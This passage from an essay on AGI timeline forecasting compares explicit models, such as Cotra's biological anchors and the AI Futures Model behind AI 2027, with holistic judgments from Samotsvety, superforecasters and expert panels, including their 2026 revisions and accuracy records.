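Alexander concludes that one wrong parameter can ruin a whole forecast. The blogger nostalgebraist had earlier made a similar complaint, that Cotra spent her time on the wrong inputs. Alexander also gives a decent reply, which is that correcting that parameter brings the forecast very close to current expectations. Other people could find the mistake because Cotra published her inputs and said how little she had studied this one.

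Hobbhahn's objection to fixed values is harder to answer. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. If she had entered algorithmic progress as a range, a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown how much the forecast depended on it.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a model that runs many simulations with different values for each input. It does not base its estimates on the human brain. Its central milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers. The first version estimated the effective compute needed for this milestone from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks that AI can complete. It extended the trend to a length that seemed sufficient for an Automated Coder.

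Automating coding lets a company run experiments faster, but it still has a limited number of chips to run them on. So the model separately tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. When AI matches the best human researcher at this too, it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the company no longer needs human researchers.

The project built the model partly to replace one it had published in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate coding and reach superintelligence in 2027. With median inputs, the old model gave January 2027 for a "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly beyond the Automated Coder. The new one gave December 2031. About one year of the difference came from revised inputs, mostly for time horizons. Two came from a lower estimate of AI's effect on research before that milestone. The old estimate was too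 high because the model left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added a year, and the need for chips to run experiments added another.

Most of these faults were in the formulas, so varying the inputs would not have exposed them. Davidson's model is open to similar objections. It treats automation as one smooth curve against compute, though progress might come in jumps, and it assumes no delay between training an AI and using it. Crox defends the smooth curve by arguing that nobody knows where to put the jumps. As for the delay, Davidson expects research groups to adopt AI quickly. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model similarly left out the time needed to train a new AI before an improved algorithm has any effect.

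The old model also influenced the scenario's date less than readers might assume. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, says the timeline and takeoff forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning. The year was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

Time horizons turned out to be an awkward foundation, since nobody knows what length is enough. The shape of the curve matters even more. With Kokotajlo's December settings, a trend that accelerates gave an Automated Coder in 2029, and a plain exponential gave 2034. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other measures. One is the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, is coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI. A simplified version takes three numbers:

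months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the part above 1. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The present uplift is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study that may have deterred the people AI helps most from taking part. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, while starting from 4, the figure from Anthropic's survey of its own staff, moves it to autumn 2027.

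All three measures gave similar dates in the full model, and Kokotajlo became more confident as a result. The agreement deserves less weight than he gave it, because the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simplified version before choosing his inputs.

### How modellers adjust their own forecasts

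Each of the project's forecasters adjusts the model's output to reach their own forecast. The *AI 2027* model's overall forecast for a superhuman coder, as opposed to the single run with median inputs, was December 2028. Lifland's own forecast was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. When the new model came out, he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He also moved the new model's date for an Automated Coder from late 2030 into 2032, to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

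Kokotajlo noticed in December 2025 that the model clashed with his intuition. He had trouble believing that an Automated Coder was more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five, but decided that his intuition was probably wrong. He mostly followed the model and added a year for caution.

Their medians for an Automated Coder then moved earlier twice, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the August update record:

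| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | – | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | – | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

In April they cited new time-horizon results and the rapid spread of coding agents. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The forecasters still disagree even though they share a model. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance only by October 2070.

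They also compare events with the scenario itself. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. These estimates are averages of very different things, such as benchmark scores, revenue and data-centre construction. In the February grading, AI's speed-up of research, which drives the rest of the scenario, had reached only 17% of what was predicted.

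Judgment can also move a trend forecast earlier. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster than that trend. Within weeks, METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The new estimate was very noisy, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra thought she had adjusted her forecast too little.

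### The November 2026 revision

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. In Crox's central scenario, AI barely changes the overall pace of research until 2028.

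Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The report was the main reason the forecasters moved their dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. They put a 35% to 65% chance on AI being able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

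If they are right, Lifland's two adjustments made his forecasts less accurate, and Kokotajlo's intuition was better than the model he deferred to. The corrections to the *AI 2027* model would also have made its predicted date less accurate, even though they fixed real faults.

To get a new date, the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, which gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. This is a shaky use of the model because it relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model, and the forecasters don't yet know why the model was wrong. Their simpler extrapolations don't depend on those runs and mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

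Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's evidence but objects to how the AI Futures Model uses it. The model treats the step from automating AI research to matching top experts in nearly every field as another milestone on the same path. People who expect a longer wait usually dispute that step, because AI may need data from other fields that is slow to collect. METR studied only AI research at one company, so its report can't settle this dispute. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains a good part of Anthropic's acceleration, so less of it may come from the feedback loop that Davidson set out to model.

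## Holistic judgment from Samotsvety and superforecasters

Eli Lifland, who adjusts the AI Futures Model's dates before reporting his own, was already publishing judgmental forecasts of AGI in 2022. He, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere had started Samotsvety as a team on the forecasting site INFER. They then recruited forecasters with very strong records, mostly from Good Judgment Open, a public tournament on world events.

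### How the forecasts are made

Organisers first choose forecasters by their track records. The company Good Judgment Inc. awards the title "Superforecaster". Most holders earned it in the earlier Good Judgment Project's tournaments, and the rest by doing very well on Good Judgment Open. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research by Mellers and colleagues which found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions.

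Before Samotsvety published its first AI forecasts, most members had read *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computation Cotra used. Members short of time skimmed it or watched a talk. The group discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. Carlsmith breaks the danger from AI into a chain of steps and gives each a probability. Members had therefore worked through an explicit model before giving their own forecasts, though it was mainly about risk rather than dates.

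Each member then states a probability, and someone combines them. In September 2022 the FTX Foundation, a charity funded by a cryptocurrency exchange, asked for the chance of AGI within 20 years. It defined AGI roughly as AI that transforms the world as much as cheap, complete substitutes for human labour would. Eleven Samotsvety members answered. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. The result was 32% within 20 years and 73% by 2100. Members disagreed widely on the 20-year question, with answers ranging from 10% to 70%.

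Eight Samotsvety members met again on 21 January 2023 because Epoch AI wanted newer figures for its literature review. This time they used the adversarial Turing test, which an AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of its human competitors, though members could follow the spirit of this rule over its letter. On average they gave a 31% chance that an AI would pass by 2030 and 63% by 2050. Their medians averaged 2041 and ranged from 2034 to 2060. Epoch AI's curve-fitting lowered the 2030 figure to 28%. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also gives 28%.

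The members said they had changed their forecasts partly because they'd had more time to think, including about whether they mostly hear arguments from one side. They had also spent a lot of time using the latest AI systems, and Microsoft was negotiating to invest billions more in OpenAI. Some of the change may come from the new definition, since a machine could pass a Turing test well before it transforms the economy.

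### Why trust a number without a formula

Judgmental forecasters can use evidence that existing models leave out. Cotra's spreadsheet, for example, has no input for a war, but Samotsvety's members thought AGI by 2030 was roughly 20% more likely if China neither blockades nor invades Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Judgmental forecasters can also change how they reason without rebuilding a model. Between the two forecasts, Samotsvety's members relied less on Laplace's rule and Davidson's priors, and more on imagining how AI would progress year by year and what might slow it down. By contrast, the AI Futures Project had to write a new model when it found that its formulas were wrong.

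The forecasters have also been scored repeatedly on their past predictions, unlike a model that makes a single prediction about an event decades away.

When Lifland ranked forecasts of AI risk by how much he would defer to them, he put individuals with good judgment who had spent a very long time on the subject first, and named Cotra and Carlsmith. He ranked Samotsvety's combined forecast second and superforecasters' third. He gave Metaculus little weight because its users have an incentive to make shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of those forecasting AI there had put in as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report.

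Forecasters who rely on holistic judgment object to explicit models mainly because the answers depend too much on assumptions they don't accept. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023), a researcher who worked with the superforecasters' organisers, thinks superforecasters would probably reject the assumptions of Cotra's model, judging by their comments. Several teams argued that AI might stop improving with scale and need new breakthroughs, in which case knowing when a developer could afford a given amount of computation would do little to predict AGI. Hadshar has a similar doubt. In a personal follow-up, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, she writes that she would change her mind if it were really hard to make the model give transformative AI a significant chance this century, but she doesn't put much weight on its middling outputs.

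### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The superforecasters took part in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and other dangers. They forecast alone, then in teams, and each team wrote up its members' arguments. The institute paid prizes for accuracy and for good arguments. It couldn't wait until 2100 to score forecasts, so for long-run questions it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

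One question was when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median expert 2046. Another question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. After the tournament, the institute asked about AGI and economic growth in a survey without prizes or teamwork.

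| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median year for the "advanced AI" system | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 21% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 85% |
| AGI by 2070 (later survey) | 13% | 25% |
| World economy grows over 15% in a year, by 2070 (later survey) | 3.75% | 16% |
| The same, by 2100 (later survey) | 3% | 10% |

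Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument did little to change either side's views. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the few AI specialists grew by 35%.

### Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

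The tournament also asked about chip prices, the cost of the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of image classifiers. Hadshar converted the median superforecaster's answers into inputs for Cotra's model. The tournament had no questions about how much computation transformative AI needs, so she kept Cotra's estimates of it.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
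| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| That cost doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Better algorithms halve the computation needed every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| *Output:* training affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| *Output:* by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| *Output:* by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
| *Output:* median | about 2050 | about 2090 |

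The 2090 date comes from the model rather than from any superforecaster's forecast, whereas 2060 and 2046 were direct answers to the question about advanced AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* puts the model's median at about 2080, but 2090 better fits the model's probabilities of 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. A straight line between those points crosses 50% in 2088. With the most aggressive superforecaster inputs the median is about 2065, and with the most conservative it falls after 2100.

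Spending accounts for more of the difference than any other input. If the cost of the largest training run starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches about $300 million in 2050. Cotra projected hundreds of billions of dollars for that year. She worked backwards from what a company would pay for a transformative model, while many superforecasters estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier.

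Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in 2022, which already exceeded the superforecasters' spending forecast for 2024. Hadshar thought Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was too high, but she expected the superforecasters' forecast to prove much more wrong. She preferred the superforecasters' view only on algorithmic progress, which they expected to be faster than Cotra did. Her own inputs gave a 53% probability by 2050, slightly higher than Cotra's.

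In the comments on Hadshar's follow-up, Daniel Kokotajlo said the spending forecasts baffled him. Someone replied that the superforecasters made those forecasts before ChatGPT and before much was known about GPT-4. Kokotajlo's larger objection was that the exercise left out the most important input, the computation requirements. If he replaced only Cotra's requirements with ones he found reasonable, the model's median moved to about 2030. Hadshar agreed that this input mattered more, but pointed out that for anyone who accepts Cotra's requirements, the superforecasters' inputs still delay the median by 40 years.

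I think the most damaging point came from another commenter, who said that if the forecasters had accepted Kokotajlo's requirements, they would probably have predicted more spending too.

People who think transformative AI is remote will expect companies to spend modestly on it, so their spending forecast can't simply be combined with someone else's view of what AI needs. The superforecasters were also far from accepting the rest of Cotra's model. With their inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they gave 3.75% when asked directly, even though the survey's threshold of 15% growth is only about half of Cotra's.

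### How accurate they were

By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to results that AI later achieved. Three of these results are benchmark scores, on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and QuALITY (questions on long texts).

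| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| *Average* | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. This may be partly because the experts' higher expectations for technology, which helped them on AI, hurt them on climate technology. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, and the experts expected more. For 2024, the experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

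Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual did no better than two simple algorithms, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favoured those algorithms. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports aggregating forecasts. But even the median didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation, which is about the simplest explicit model.

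Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and AI experts somewhat less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Experts also made large errors. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of over 1,000 expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

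### The modellers' criticisms

A reader can't inspect a judgment the way Cotra's critics inspected her spreadsheet. Samotsvety published no reasons with its 2022 forecasts because its members lacked the time to write them. When nobody can see the reasoning, it is hard to rule out Cotra's worry that people extrapolate from a single private sense of what is impressive. Written rationales help, and members of the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel of experts and superforecasters wrote over 460,000 words of them in its first three surveys. Readers can sometimes learn from a rationale why a forecast failed, as an example from 2025 below shows, but they still can't change one number in it and see how the predicted date moves.

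The answers also depend on the question. Superforecasters put advanced AI at 2060, yet gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. These are different milestones, so the two forecasts could both be right. The growth forecasts can't both be right, because they give a lower probability by 2100 than by 2070, and a cumulative probability can't fall over time. The later survey was less careful than the tournament, which may explain some of the inconsistency, but an explicit model would not produce it.

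Organisers can also cause confusion. The institute asked its panellists what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios as the best match for AI progress by 2030. Critics objected that this share isn't the probability of the scenario, and the institute revised its *Introducing LEAP* in response.

A more basic problem is that these forecasters proved their skill on near-term events. Samotsvety's record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that were settled within a year. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) partly answers this concern. It found no strong evidence that AI forecasts looking about two years ahead were worse than those looking less than a year ahead. But the forecasts only narrowly beat chance at any range, so their accuracy had little room to fall, and results from two-year forecasts are weak evidence about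 twenty-year ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems now statistically match superforecasters on a benchmark of near-term questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) had already cautioned that the human baseline dates from 2024 and that many of the questions depend more on access to data than on judgment.

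The last criticism comes from 80,000 Hours, which suspects that both Samotsvety and Metaculus attract people who are unusually interested in AI. Lifland had anticipated a version of this and calculated separate figures for the five Samotsvety members who, before joining, weren't heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously. They gave a 26% chance of AGI within 20 years, compared with 32% for the whole group, but a slightly higher chance than the group by 2100. This suggests the movement's influence was modest, but those five may still have been unusually interested in AI. Avoiding such people also has a drawback, because the tournament's superforecasters knew less about AI and badly underestimated it.

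### What a good year of forecasting proves

If people who expect AGI soon also predicted the next year's AI progress better than others did, that would be a reason to trust their timelines. Epoch AI could check this with a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop in 2025. Half of them expected AI that beats humans at every task by 2030.

Their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly good. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were 7 points too high on a software-engineering benchmark and 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Judging from the rationales, the Cybench forecast may have been too low because many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting scores that made their models look dangerous. The biggest surprise was the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and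 xAI, which reached $30.4 billion a year, compared with a median forecast of $16 billion.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did very slightly better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). A year of benchmark results therefore didn't show which group had the better timelines. One reason is that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI late, if they think benchmarks measure little of what AGI requires. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Cotra came third out of the survey's 421 respondents, which suggests that the same person can build models and judge well.

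### Judgmental forecasts in 2026

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Superforecasters had been more sceptical than experts in 2022 but no longer were, though the definition and many of the participants had also changed.

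Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their median falls in the late 2050s. Both groups were forecasting whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could happen some time after AGI arrives.

Metaculus users forecast much earlier dates. Their median in July was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. As recently as February, 80,000 Hours had recorded a median of 2033. Their definition is harder to meet than the panel's because it includes robotics, but easier in that it doesn't require the system to do most remote jobs.

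Individual forecasters have also shortened their timelines. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, mainly because of what AI's progress in mathematics implies for AI research.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has revised his forecast less. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he put the full automation of remote work about 30 years away. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that by November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI research will speed itself up explosively within three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better algorithms alone, with a fixed supply of chips and data, can keep that feedback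 loop going through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect that they can.
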